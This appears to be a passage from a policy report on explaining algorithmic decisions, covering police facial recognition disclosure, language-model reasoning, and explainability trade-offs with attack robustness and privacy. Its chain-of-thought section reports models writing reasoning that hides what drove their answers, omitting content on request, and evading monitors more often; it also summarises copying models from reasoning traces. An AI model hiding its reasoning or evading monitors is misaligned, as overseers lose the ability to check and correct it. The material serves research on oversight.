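The trial judge compared this to a tip from an informant who had admitted to being unreliable, and excluded everything found in the search, including a pistol. The appeal court reversed the ruling and sent the case back because the trial judge had made no findings on whether the statement was false or misleading. For hidden inferences, it applied a test of how relevant the inference is to the warrant and how complex the reasoning behind it is. A face match seems to be both highly relevant and complex, but the court left that for the trial judge to decide.

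The prosecution made a serious argument that there may have been enough evidence for a warrant without the match, because detectives had compared the pictures themselves and had watched the man go in and out of the flat. When the State later appealed again, civil-liberties groups and defence lawyers opposed it in the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The search had returned "multiple photos of multiple people", according to the defence lawyers' association NACDL in *Ohio v. Tolbert*, but the judge did not know that.

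A federal judge in Kentucky went further in November 2026. Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a facial recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge saw good reason to think a full account of the identification would have prevented the warrant. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only allows the lawsuit to continue.

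In a Florida case, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that an officer sought a warrant against a man named Dillon without disclosing that the picture given to the software was of poor quality, that number-plate readers had not placed Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the crime, and that his distinctive features did not match the suspect's. The court has not yet tested these allegations. But disclosing all of this, or the extra candidates in Tolbert's case, would have taught criminals almost nothing about avoiding a match, because everyone already knows that covering one's face helps.

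### London's published rules

London's Metropolitan Police has shown that a force can disclose a good deal about how it uses live facial recognition, which scans faces in public places and compares them with watchlists. Its policy sets out who may go on a watchlist and limits scanning to crime and missing-person hotspots, protective security operations, and places where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. Two claimants argued that this still left officers too much discretion, but in April 2026 the court found the rules on why, where and against whom police may use the technology clear enough, according to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026). The commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, called the judgment an important victory for public safety, as Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reports. The force evidently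 believes it can still find people after disclosing in general terms where it looks for them.

The case was narrow because the claimants did not challenge the policy's proportionality or bring a separate equality claim. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this left significant questions unanswered.

General rules also don't explain a particular match. Police stopped one of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, near London Bridge in 2024 because the software had matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. Showing him the picture might have quickly cleared up the mistake, but it would also have revealed that the police were looking for his brother. That could have helped his brother evade them, even though the picture disclosed nothing about how the software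 worked.

### Who needs which information

Much of the conflict comes from treating disclosure as a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The people involved need different things.

| Recipient | What they need | What they can usually do without |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | The fact that police used a system, the main facts it relied on, and a way to correct them | Exact weights and thresholds |
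| Defence lawyer | The input, the settings, other candidates, error rates, and access for an expert | Permission to publish the material |
| Officer | How reliable the result is and what to check before acting on it | The formula |
| Judge | What the system produced, what officers saw for themselves, and any evidence pointing the other way | The code, unless its reliability is in dispute |
| Independent auditor | The system in use, its records, and outcomes for different groups | Names of informants |

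Judges need to understand AI-generated police reports as well as scores and matches. In November 2026, an Arizona judge released a drink-driving suspect because an AI-generated police report made it impossible to determine whether there were grounds for the arrest, according to *Maricopa County court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* (Hatchett, 2026). A judge in that position needs to know which statements in the report are the officer's own observations.

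### How each means of disclosure fails

People can learn the rules from public documentation, but officers may not follow them. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) publishes a police policy under which a face match alone is not grounds for an arrest. Osorio's complaint describes a similar rule at the department that arrested him, but he still went to jail.

The reasons given for an individual decision can be true and still leave out an algorithm's role in it. Cushing (2026) quotes a report by the news site 404 Media that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass leads to local police, who pull drivers over without suspecting them of a specific crime. A driver who hears only about a minor traffic offence has no reason to ask about the financial analysis. A useful rule would require officers to disclose what prompted their interest as well as the legal ground for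 the stop, at least when the case reaches a court.

A protective order lets the defence examine secret material but forbids sharing it further. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), for example, a New Jersey appeal court ordered access on these terms to the source code of a program that analyses mixed DNA samples. This addresses most of the concern about evasion, since the information goes to a lawyer and an expert who face penalties for leaking it. But the lawyer may be unable to discuss it with the client, who knows the facts best, or warn other lawyers about a fault that affects their cases. Experts are also expensive, and a defendant who accepts an early plea bargain may never obtain such an order.

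In a closed review, the judge sees material withheld from the affected person. This protects secrets best but excludes the person most likely to spot a factual error. Under English law, that person may learn little. In *R (Ansari) v Chief Constable of North Wales Police*, a 2026 case about a phone seized under terrorism law, the High Court held that a heightened duty of disclosure did not apply and rejected any intermediate level, according to the Inner Temple Library's *Policing Disclosure* (2026). The case did not involve AI, but police could make the same argument about a risk score. A closed review also depends on the authority's cooperation, and in the SyRI case the State did not give even the court verifiable information.

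Public registers list systems but do not show people whether a system has been used on them. The Dutch government had to announce each SyRI project in its official gazette, and people could ask to see the register of risk reports, but they first had to suspect they were in it. The EU's register for police AI will not be open to the public.

An independent auditor can examine the secret criteria on the public's behalf, though a dishonest operator may mislead auditors too. The British government plans to create such a role. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes specific legal powers for police and an oversight body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. Digital rights groups had already sent the Home Office a list of protections they consider the minimum necessary, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*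 (2026).

The power to start an investigation without a complaint would matter as much as the power to punish, because someone who never learns that police ran a facial recognition search cannot file a complaint about it. In Austria, police compared a photo from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and investigated an innocent person. The data protection authority found this unlawful after the digital rights group epicenter.works filed a complaint, according to the group's *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*.

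## Language models that explain their own answers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, generate text one word or part of a word at a time. If a user asks a model why it gave an answer, it generates the explanation in the same way. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers call these steps a chain of thought, or the model's reasoning.

Unlike SHAP values and saliency maps, these explanations are not computed from the model by a formula. An auditor with the small model and the same settings could recompute its SHAP values for the input (3, 4). If a language model flagged that input, it could write that *b* was too high, that both features were high, or that the input resembled earlier cases, and nothing in the way it generates text would force the explanation to be true.

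Whether a model writes its explanation before or after its answer also matters. Each new word depends on all the text before it, so the explanation can influence the answer only if the model writes it first.

Police already use AI-generated text to record their grounds for acting, as in the Arizona drink-driving case. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists critical national infrastructure as a setting where AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, may work. A hospital could also ask a model to assess a patient's file and give its reasons, and a security team could do the same with an alert.

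### Copying a model from its reasoning

People who copy a conventional model usually want its decision rule, while those who copy a language model are more likely to want its skill at solving problems. A language model's written reasoning is good training material for such a copy. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured how well this training works. They used DeepSeek-R1, which returns its full reasoning, and trained two smaller models, Qwen and Llama, on its replies to 10,000 questions.

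They also tested whether hiding the reasoning would have protected it. They trained another model to write plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and, in one version, a summary of the original reasoning. This model had learned from a much weaker model than DeepSeek-R1. The table shows scores on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems.

| Training material taken from DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen | Llama |
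|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| Answers | 21.6% | 17.2% |
| Answers and summaries | 24.0% | 18.2% |
| Answers, with reasoning rebuilt from them | 29.7% | 16.3% |
| Answers, with reasoning rebuilt from them and the summaries | 36.3% | 24.2% |
| Answers and full reasoning | 43.7% | 23.8% |

Training Qwen on the full reasoning added 15.4 percentage points over the untrained model. Reasoning rebuilt with the help of summaries added 8 points, and reasoning rebuilt from answers alone added 1.4. The full reasoning gave a 22-point advantage over training on answers alone, but that comparison overstates the benefit because training on the answers left Qwen worse than it was before. For Llama, the summaries were enough to match the full reasoning.

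Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding a model's reasoning does not prevent theft. On these figures, most of the copier's gain came from the summaries, and it would have gained very little if the provider had withheld them too.

Summaries help a copier less when the helper model is stronger. In a second experiment, the target was GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model whose reasoning OpenAI hides, and the helper had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Collecting 10,000 replies cost about $173. Qwen then scored 43.7% on JEEBench with the summaries and 41.6% without them. But it also scored 43.7% when trained directly on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so GPT-5.4 mini's replies added nothing on that test. On a set of competition mathematics problems, they added 3.8 points. The researchers expect the attack to be most useful when the target is much stronger than any model the copier can already use, as the most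 advanced commercial models are.

### Personal data in the reasoning

Reasoning text may contain a patient's record in plain words, whereas an attacker who steals the patient's SHAP values has to work backwards to the record. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) examined this risk with protected records about third parties that the models had to keep confidential. Across four model families with a reasoning mode, 3% to 49% of complete replies revealed protected information only in the reasoning. One small model, Olmo 3 7B Think, repeated protected records in up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data.

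Reasoning helps protect the people in the records if readers see only the answer, but exposes them more if readers can also see the reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the model Qwen3 8B leaked protected information in 55% of its answers. Switching it on cut that to 42%, but 65% of replies then contained a leak in the answer or the reasoning. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) found the same pattern in tests of four models on 1,000 cases each. Reasoning lowered the share of answers that leaked a sensitive conclusion from 89.4% to 81.4%. In another 11% of replies, the conclusion appeared only in the reasoning, so 92.4% of full replies revealed it.

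Instructing models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning has little effect. In the 2026 study, it made no significant difference for any model. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) reports that models told to write placeholders such as "address" still used at least one real item of data 19% to 78% of the time, and that forcibly anonymizing the reasoning made the models considerably less useful.

Summaries of a model's reasoning can also leak confidential information. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had to keep a password secret. Its answers almost never disclosed the password, but the summaries of its reasoning often did.

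### Reasons that did not drive the answer

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, though an official reading it may assume that it does. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. The model may settle on an answer first and then generate a plausible case for it. It may need to write at length to reach the answer, even though the words do not reflect the calculation. Or the wording may encode information that a human reader would miss.

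Each failure needs its own test. To detect an answer settled in advance, a tester adds a detail that should not matter, then checks whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the detail. Suppose a police force uses a language model to advise which thefts to investigate. The tester submits 200 reports twice, the second time with a note that the victim is homeless. The advice changes in 40 cases, and the reasoning mentions the note in 10 of them. In the other 30, an officer would read reasons that leave out what changed the advice. The tester should also submit some reports twice without the note, since a language model's answers can vary by chance. This test can detect only the influences that the tester thinks to add.

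For the second failure, testers alter or delete part of the reasoning and see whether the answers get worse. For the third, they reword the reasoning while keeping its meaning. According to Davies and Bearman, no leading developer publishes results for all three. Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. However, a study of 18 leading models by Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of themselves help people predict how the models will behave.

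Models have recently become much better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. In AISI's tests with mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and found a similar limit, probably 15 to 40 minutes.

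The analysts in Rajhans's experiment spent about 20 seconds on each alert. If the mathematics results apply even roughly to such work, a model like GPT-6 Astra could classify the alert without writing any reasoning, and any reasoning it did write might not have affected its decision. Written reasoning is better evidence of how a model handled a long investigation, because the model probably still needs to write things down during one.

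AISI also asked models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to omit content, the result does not show how often they do so in ordinary use. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had said that models' poor control over their reasoning was good news for monitoring.

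*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), examines what makes models easier or harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and some changes to their architecture have the same effect. Later training by reward, and training on text that other models wrote, can give models more control over what they write. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but Wang and colleagues conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

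Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected. Recent models also evade monitors more often than earlier ones. AISI still considers monitoring useful, and reasoning that reveals a forbidden motive remains worth investigating, but reasoning that looks innocent is weaker evidence than it was a year ago.

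### What the main providers release

Anthropic's developer documentation states that the text users see is a summary of the model's reasoning and "never the raw chain of thought". Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for using summaries. It returns the full reasoning only as an encrypted copy, which the customer's software sends back to continue a conversation. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) shows that the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return summaries. Claude Mythos Preview returns no reasoning text by default, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*.

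OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers who download and run gpt-oss can pass on its full reasoning, but says that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". Google's Gemini returns "thought summaries", according to *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026), which also notes that OpenAI and Google are among the companies that have reported attempts to copy their models. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) gives other reasons to hide reasoning, which can contain user data and secrets and can expose how a model's safety mechanisms work.

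A hospital that rents a model from one of these companies therefore cannot give a patient or an auditor the full reasoning, because the only readable version it receives is a summary. Without the full text, nobody at the hospital can check what the summary left out. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers has the full text, but has to protect it as carefully as the patient files given to the model.

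### What auditors need to see

Auditors have a strong case for access to a model's original reasoning text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher quoted by The Stack, wrote that it "has no good substitute now". Outside testers also need that text to check a provider's claims about how readable or faithful the reasoning is.

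Most of the security reasons for keeping a model's raw reasoning secret concern public release, and they apply less strongly to sharing it with a few vetted people. Davies and Bearman recommend giving it to governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies. Some developers have already shared it under agreed terms with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Google DeepMind has said it may grant such access where an assurance task justifies it.

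The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires less. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including external evaluators' reports and five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). These samples would help the office judge a model in general, but a suspect who wants to know why a model recommended an arrest would need the reasoning from their own case.

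Protecting personal data can also make a model's reasoning less useful to auditors. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in the reasoning during training may teach the model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. Training a model never to write down a patient's diagnosis could plausibly have a similar effect, so that the diagnosis still influences the answer but no longer appears in the reasoning. Removing personal data from a copy of the finished reasoning avoids this, provided auditors can still access the original.

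## Deciding whether withholding an explanation makes a system safer

Anthropic hides its models' raw reasoning to prevent misuse, and a hospital or security vendor may want to withhold SHAP values or counterfactuals for similar reasons. People who say that explainability weakens a system may mean that the model makes more errors under attack, that the same attack takes less effort, or that a readable model is easier to fool than an opaque one. Withholding explanations is a sensible response to only some of these separate claims.

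### Whether an explained model makes more errors

Computing an explanation after training changes nothing in the model. Suppose an attacker can change each feature of the small model, 2*a* + *b* − 8, by up to ε. The most they can lower the score is

$$\varepsilon \times (|2| + |1|) = 3\varepsilon$$

The input (3, 4) scores 2, so it stays flagged as long as ε is below about 0.67. Publishing the gradient only saves the attacker from having to find out which way to change the input, and the limit on ε stays the same.

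How much withholding an explanation helps depends on what else the attacker can do. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested network intrusion detectors against attackers with different kinds of access. Under the larger of two limits on how far the attacker could alter the traffic features, an attack that used a convolutional neural network's gradients cut detection to 22.0%. An attack that learned only from the detector's answers to queries cut it to 18.7%, while one prepared on a surrogate model left it at 75.8%. Hiding this detector's gradients would have given it considerable protection against an attacker who could not query it, but none against one who could query it freely.

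### What a slower attack is worth

In Milli and colleagues' experiment on copying a model trained on handwritten digits, the attack needed 1,000 queries without gradients and 10 with them. If a service allowed each account 100 queries a day, the attack would take ten days from one account without gradients and minutes with them.

The ten days matter if something can interrupt the attack before they end. An operator who replaces the model every week gives the attacker at most 700 answers from any one version. An operator with a 10% chance each day of noticing the account has a 65% chance of catching it before the attack is complete, because the chance of missing it on all ten days is 0.9^10, or 35%. An intruder using a stolen password may have only hours before somebody changes it.

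In other cases the delay offers little protection. A competitor who wants to copy a model that will stay in use for years can wait ten days, or open ten accounts and finish in one day. Delaying the exposure of a patient's test results by a week does little good, because they will be just as private then. A daily limit also does not slow an attack that needs only one explained answer, such as the membership test that uses LIME.

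NIST notes that testing models before deployment, even without any guarantee, can make attacks harder than would-be attackers are able or willing to attempt. Withholding an explanation can also deter an impatient attacker. But NIST also cites a proof that detecting maliciously altered inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. An operator who relies on detecting attacks would therefore do better to watch for suspicious patterns across many queries than to judge each input alone.

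### The case against secrecy, and the reply

Security engineers usually assume that the enemy knows how a system works, a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. They keep only a small secret, such as a key, which they can replace quickly if it leaks. The list of features that a detector relies on is a poor secret by this standard. Developers, support staff and customers may have seen it, attackers can estimate it from a surrogate model, and if it leaks, the operator has to retrain the detector.

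The counterargument is that attackers do worse when they have to guess. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) measured this with nine attacks and 181 image classifiers, some of which had defences such as the adversarial training described earlier. Without querying the target, the attacker altered images until a surrogate model misclassified them, then submitted them to the target. The attacks generally worked best when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended, so an attacker benefits from knowing whether the target has a defence.

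The table shows the share of images that targets misclassified under one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

An operator who announces that the target is defended can expect an attacker with a defended surrogate, and an error rate of 36.41%. An operator who stays silent can do slightly better by using an undefended model for a random share *q* of the time. The best share is the one that makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

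$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q)$$

This gives *q* = 21.5% and an error rate of 36.07%, so withholding the explanation benefits the operator by 0.34 percentage points. Across all nine attacks and two sets of images, disclosure left the operator worse off in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points.

Having a defence mattered far more than hiding it. On CIFAR-10, averaged over the nine attacks, undefended models misclassified 77.4% of images when the surrogate was also undefended, while defended models misclassified 21.3% against a typical defended surrogate. The operator in the ImageNet example could publish the 21.5% figure, since an attacker who knew it would still do equally well with either surrogate. Only the choice of model for the next image is worth hiding, and it is the kind of small, easily replaced secret that Kerckhoffs recommended.

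Fenaux and colleagues calculated these figures for attackers who choose their surrogate sensibly. Secrecy might hinder less careful attackers more. On CIFAR-10, the same attack made defended models misclassify 29.5% of images with a defended surrogate but only 15.7% with an undefended one, so an attacker who wrongly assumed there was no defence would lose almost 14 percentage points. The study also covered only one fact about the model. A gradient or a set of SHAP values reveals much more, so the study's small figures are a poor guide to how much releasing those would help attackers.

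Their attacker also had training data similar to the target model's, which many real attackers lack. Building a good surrogate requires such data, and it is easy to get for everyday photographs but much harder to get for hospital records or a particular power station's sensor readings. Secrecy is therefore most valuable where data are scarce, queries are limited and the attacker has little time.

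### How explanations can strengthen a model

A detector is brittle if it relies on features that an attacker can change freely. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) applied eight attacks to 200 malware samples. One of the detectors tested was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a file according to the most similar known files. All of the samples evaded it when it used the standard EMBER features, but only 6.5% did when it used hand-selected features.

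The researchers' result shows what better features can achieve, but it doesn't show that explanations are needed to find them. Still, a ranking of features is an obvious place to start looking. For example, the time-to-live counter dominated Mangiacapre and colleagues' network detector. Developers seem to have received little help of this kind. In Nadeem and colleagues' review of security research, only 22.3% of studies supported model designers.

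This benefit is a reason to produce explanations and show them to developers. It doesn't require publishing them, because a developer can remove a brittle feature without telling anyone outside the company about it. An operator who avoids the risk of a leak by not computing explanations also loses this benefit.

### Whether models trained to resist attack are easier to explain

Adversarial training tends to produce clearer saliency maps, and a small example shows why. Suppose malicious and harmless files differ by 3 units in feature *a* and by 1 unit in feature *c*, and a linear model must score them 6 apart. Weights of (1.8, 0.6) and (2, 0) both work, since 1.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 6 and 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6.

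Ordinary training often penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 3.6 for the first pair and 4 for the second, (2, 0). It therefore favours the first pair, which uses both features. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can move the score by up to half the sum of the weights, which is 1.2 for the first pair and 1.0 for the second. Training against this attacker therefore favours the second pair, and the explanation then includes one feature instead of two.

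Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the network grow and the permitted attack shrinks, a method closely related to adversarial training picks, from among the most accurate classifiers, one that balances small gradients against low complexity. Gradient size here is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and keeping it small tends to push most entries towards zero. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the same tendency in much deeper networks when they limited the attack's change to each pixel, but not when they limited its total Euclidean length.

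In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under attack from 4.8% to 54.3% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 90.9% to 80.5%. The attack used the model's exact gradients, so the adversarially trained model classified more than half the images correctly even with nothing hidden from the attacker.

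The maps became sparser, and adding noise to the image changed them less. By another measure they became less stable, because they could change noticeably while the model's output hardly changed. Blurring the network's internal signals restored some of that stability. Sixty-five graduate students also rated, on a five-point scale, whether each map gave them enough information to understand the decision. The average rating was 2.08 for the ordinary model, 2.99 for the robust one and 3.33 for the robust one with blurring. Ratings of trust rose too, but as in the melanoma study, more trust need not mean better decisions.

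In these experiments, robustness and the clarity of explanations improved together, but accuracy fell. An operator who needs all three may have to accept more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and in a hospital those mistakes could harm more patients than attackers would.

### Readable models compared with explained opaque ones

A readable model offers an exact explanation, whereas LIME or a surrogate only approximates an opaque model. But requiring readability leaves fewer models to choose from, so accuracy on the training data can only stay the same or fall, as Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK: Taming the Triangle*. By the same logic, the most robust possible model may not be readable. Ordinary training doesn't search for the most robust model, however, so a readable model can still be more robust than the opaque one it replaces.

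*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) compared models that predict the emotional character of music. Under attack, the interpretable model lost much less performance than two opaque ones. It was about as robust as adversarially trained opaque models, although it had not been trained on altered recordings.

Results in other fields don't support a general rule. In the test of intrusion detectors, the most robust models were random forests and boosted trees, which Nadeem and colleagues class as black boxes. A search of every permitted change proved that the random forests still detected at least 98.8% of attacks under the larger limit on changes. The researchers had not expected tree ensembles to do so well, because attacks designed for them had succeeded before. The search does not show why these models were robust.

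Some deep networks with built-in explanations have their own weaknesses. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) tested its model on phishing websites. Attacks limited to small changes succeeded about 6% of the time, while those allowed larger changes succeeded about half the time. Concept bottleneck models score a picture on concepts that people can name, such as "long beak", and then decide from those scores. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) argues that this gives an attacker a short, meaningful list of targets instead of thousands of obscure ones. The attacker still needs a way to change the concept scores, either from inside the system or by altering the picture.

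Prototype-based networks justify a decision by pointing to learned examples that the image resembles. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, manipulated those examples and planted backdoors in such networks. They warn of a false sense of security, because people readily believe a resemblance they can see. Neither weakness applies to a short list of rules, because the rules themselves make the decision.

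For an operator, the type of model probably matters less than the features it uses. Rudin's three rules for predicting arrest use age, sex and criminal history, so someone who reads them learns almost nothing about how to get a different result. A rule that flags packets longer than 500 bytes would be useless once an attacker read it. An opaque model that relied mainly on packet length would be nearly as easy to evade, and its owner might never notice. Operators also don't have to publish a readable model. They can use it internally, check it line by line, and release only what each recipient needs.

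### NIST's position

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning states that "there are trade-offs between explainability and adversarial robustness", citing two references but giving no measurements. The first reference is a study of interpretability and fairness. The second has a title about balancing privacy and access in health data, but its entry seems to mix up two publications, since it gives identifiers for two different articles. Neither title mentions robustness. Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, lists the same trade-off in a presentation and says it is impossible to maximise all the qualities of trustworthy AI at once. The taxonomy says only that this "may not be possible".

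The sentence is therefore weak evidence that explanations make models fragile, and the experiments with adversarial training suggest the opposite. NIST's practical advice is sounder. In most cases there is no mathematically best compromise, so an organisation has to decide which qualities matter most for a particular use. It should measure them together and reject any design if another is better on one quality and at least as good on the rest. For example, if two detectors catch the same share of attacks and give equally useful explanations, but one is more resistant to attack, the organisation can reject the other. Choosing among the remaining designs is harder because each is better at something.

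### When to release, limit or refuse

An operator can settle most cases by asking these questions in order.

1. Does the law entitle this person to an explanation? If so, the operator can choose a form that reveals less but cannot simply refuse.
2. What will the recipient do with it? Someone checking for a mistake in their record needs the main facts, and a developer looking for brittle features needs the full ranking. If nobody can name a use, and no law requires the explanation, refuse it.
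3. How much better does the best attack become with it? If a fair test finds almost no difference, release it.
4. Can people change the features it names without giving up what they were trying to do? A criminal record is safe to name to the person it concerns. A feature that an attacker can alter for free calls for a limited explanation, and for work on the model.
5. Would a delay help? Limit the detail or the number of requests if the operator will update the model or investigate in the meantime, or if the attacker cannot wait. Otherwise the limit buys nothing.
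6. Could a single explanation do lasting harm? Exact SHAP values can reveal another patient's test results, so refuse them to anyone who has no right to see the record itself. A summary that leaves out the values may still be possible.
7. What happens if it leaks anyway? If a leaked list of features would let anyone through, withhold the list for now and replace the model, because the system is relying on a secret that the operator may already have lost.

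## Choosing controls and checking that they work

An operator who decides to release a limited explanation must still choose how to limit it. Most published defences protect only one thing. For example, a method that hides who was in the training data may do nothing to stop a competitor from copying the model. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend matching each defence to what needs protection and to how the explanation reaches the attacker. The table is based largely on their analysis.

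| Control | What it protects | Routes it covers | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | Records in the training data | All except insiders who hold the data | New patients' records; the model |
| Noise, clipping or masking | Training records or hidden attributes, depending on the design | Release by the service; second-hand reports | Explanations that attackers derive themselves |
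| Private counterfactuals | The model | Release by the service | Other kinds of explanation; derived explanations |
| Randomised feature rankings | The list of most important features | Release by the service | Rankings taken from a surrogate |
| Query limits and identity checks | The model | Release by the service; derivation from its answers | Attacks that need only one answer; stolen reports |
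| Access control, encryption and deletion | The record behind each report | Second-hand reports; insiders | Copies that recipients share |
| Privacy tests before publication | Training records and the model | Published summary models | Attacks that researchers discover later |

The last control matters because summary models could leak more about the training data than the original model did in a study by Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti, cited by Oksuz and colleagues. This control is easy to skip because a summary model looks harmless.

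### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much the result of a computation can depend on any one record. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ by a single patient, and let *M* be a training method that involves some randomness. The method is differentially private if, for every set *S* of models it might produce,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

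When ε is small, training with the patient's record gives almost the same range of models as training without it. The term δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If we ignore δ, an attack with a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a patient whose record was not used in training has at most an *e*^ε% chance of correctly flagging one whose record was. This limit is 2.7% for ε = 1 and 20% for ε = 3. For ε = 10 it is far above 100%, so the guarantee gives no protection against this attack.

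The usual method is DP-SGD, which modifies standard training. Normally, each record contributes an adjustment to the model's parameters that would reduce the error on that record. DP-SGD scales down any adjustment above a fixed size, averages the adjustments over a batch of records and adds random noise. This limits how much any one patient can affect the model, and the noise hides the small effect that remains.

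Oksuz and colleagues, citing Patel, Shokri and Zick, note that an explanation computed only from the finished private model has the same privacy guarantee as the model. The guarantee doesn't cover an explanation method that uses the original records. Ezzeddine and colleagues trained models privately on their EEG data, but built the counterfactual generator from the same training data. With ε = 3, the attack found 27% of members without counterfactuals and 79% with them. About two thirds of its identifications were correct in both cases. Private training also lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 87%. A hospital in this position would get more wrong predictions and still lose much of the protection. The experiment does not show how much of the leak came from the generator's use of the data, because it did not include a generator that relied on the private model alone.

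Ben Hmida and colleagues observed a similar weakness in ProtoDash, which explains a prediction by showing representative examples. On one set of photographs, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 14.9% of members without private training and still identified 13.8% with it (ε = 8).

Private training does not protect new patients, because their records were never in the training data. If private training changed the small model's weights from (2, 1) to (1.9, 1.1), the inversion attack described earlier would work just as well with the new weights. Private training also does not stop a competitor from copying the model, because the new rule is as easy to copy as the old one.

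The experiments in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* support the first point. Private training reduced the success of attacks on hidden attributes such as race and sex in only 44% of cases, and in the others it generally helped the attacker. On hospital records, the model's accuracy at predicting readmission fell from 56.5%, already only slightly better than guessing, to about 50%, which is no better than guessing because half the patients in the data were readmitted. Synthetic training data, which imitate the real records statistically, did little better, reducing attack success in 48% of cases.

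Training on fewer records can protect some of them with little loss of accuracy. Ezzeddine and colleagues had the model select the EEG records it would learn most from. The model trained on 77% of the records and lost one percentage point of accuracy. An attacker cannot expose the rest as training data, because the model never trained on them. But the selected records remained vulnerable, and an attack using counterfactuals still found 72% of them.

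### Adding noise to explanations

Other defences change the explanation rather than the model. Ben Hmida and colleagues do this in three steps. If an explanation contains the values 9, 3, 0.2 and −4, clipping to a range of −5 to 5 turns the 9 into a 5, which removes an extreme value that might identify a training record. Masking then sets values close to zero, such as the 0.2, to exactly zero. The last step adds a little random noise to every value. For methods with adjustable settings, such as LIME and SHAP, the researchers also search for settings that leak less information, such as dividing an image into fewer pieces.

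These measures cut leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. On one set of photographs, the share of members that the attack could identify from SHAP values fell from 5% to zero. Other explanation methods still leaked. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, exposed 15.9% of members on a set of road signs, down from 43.5%.

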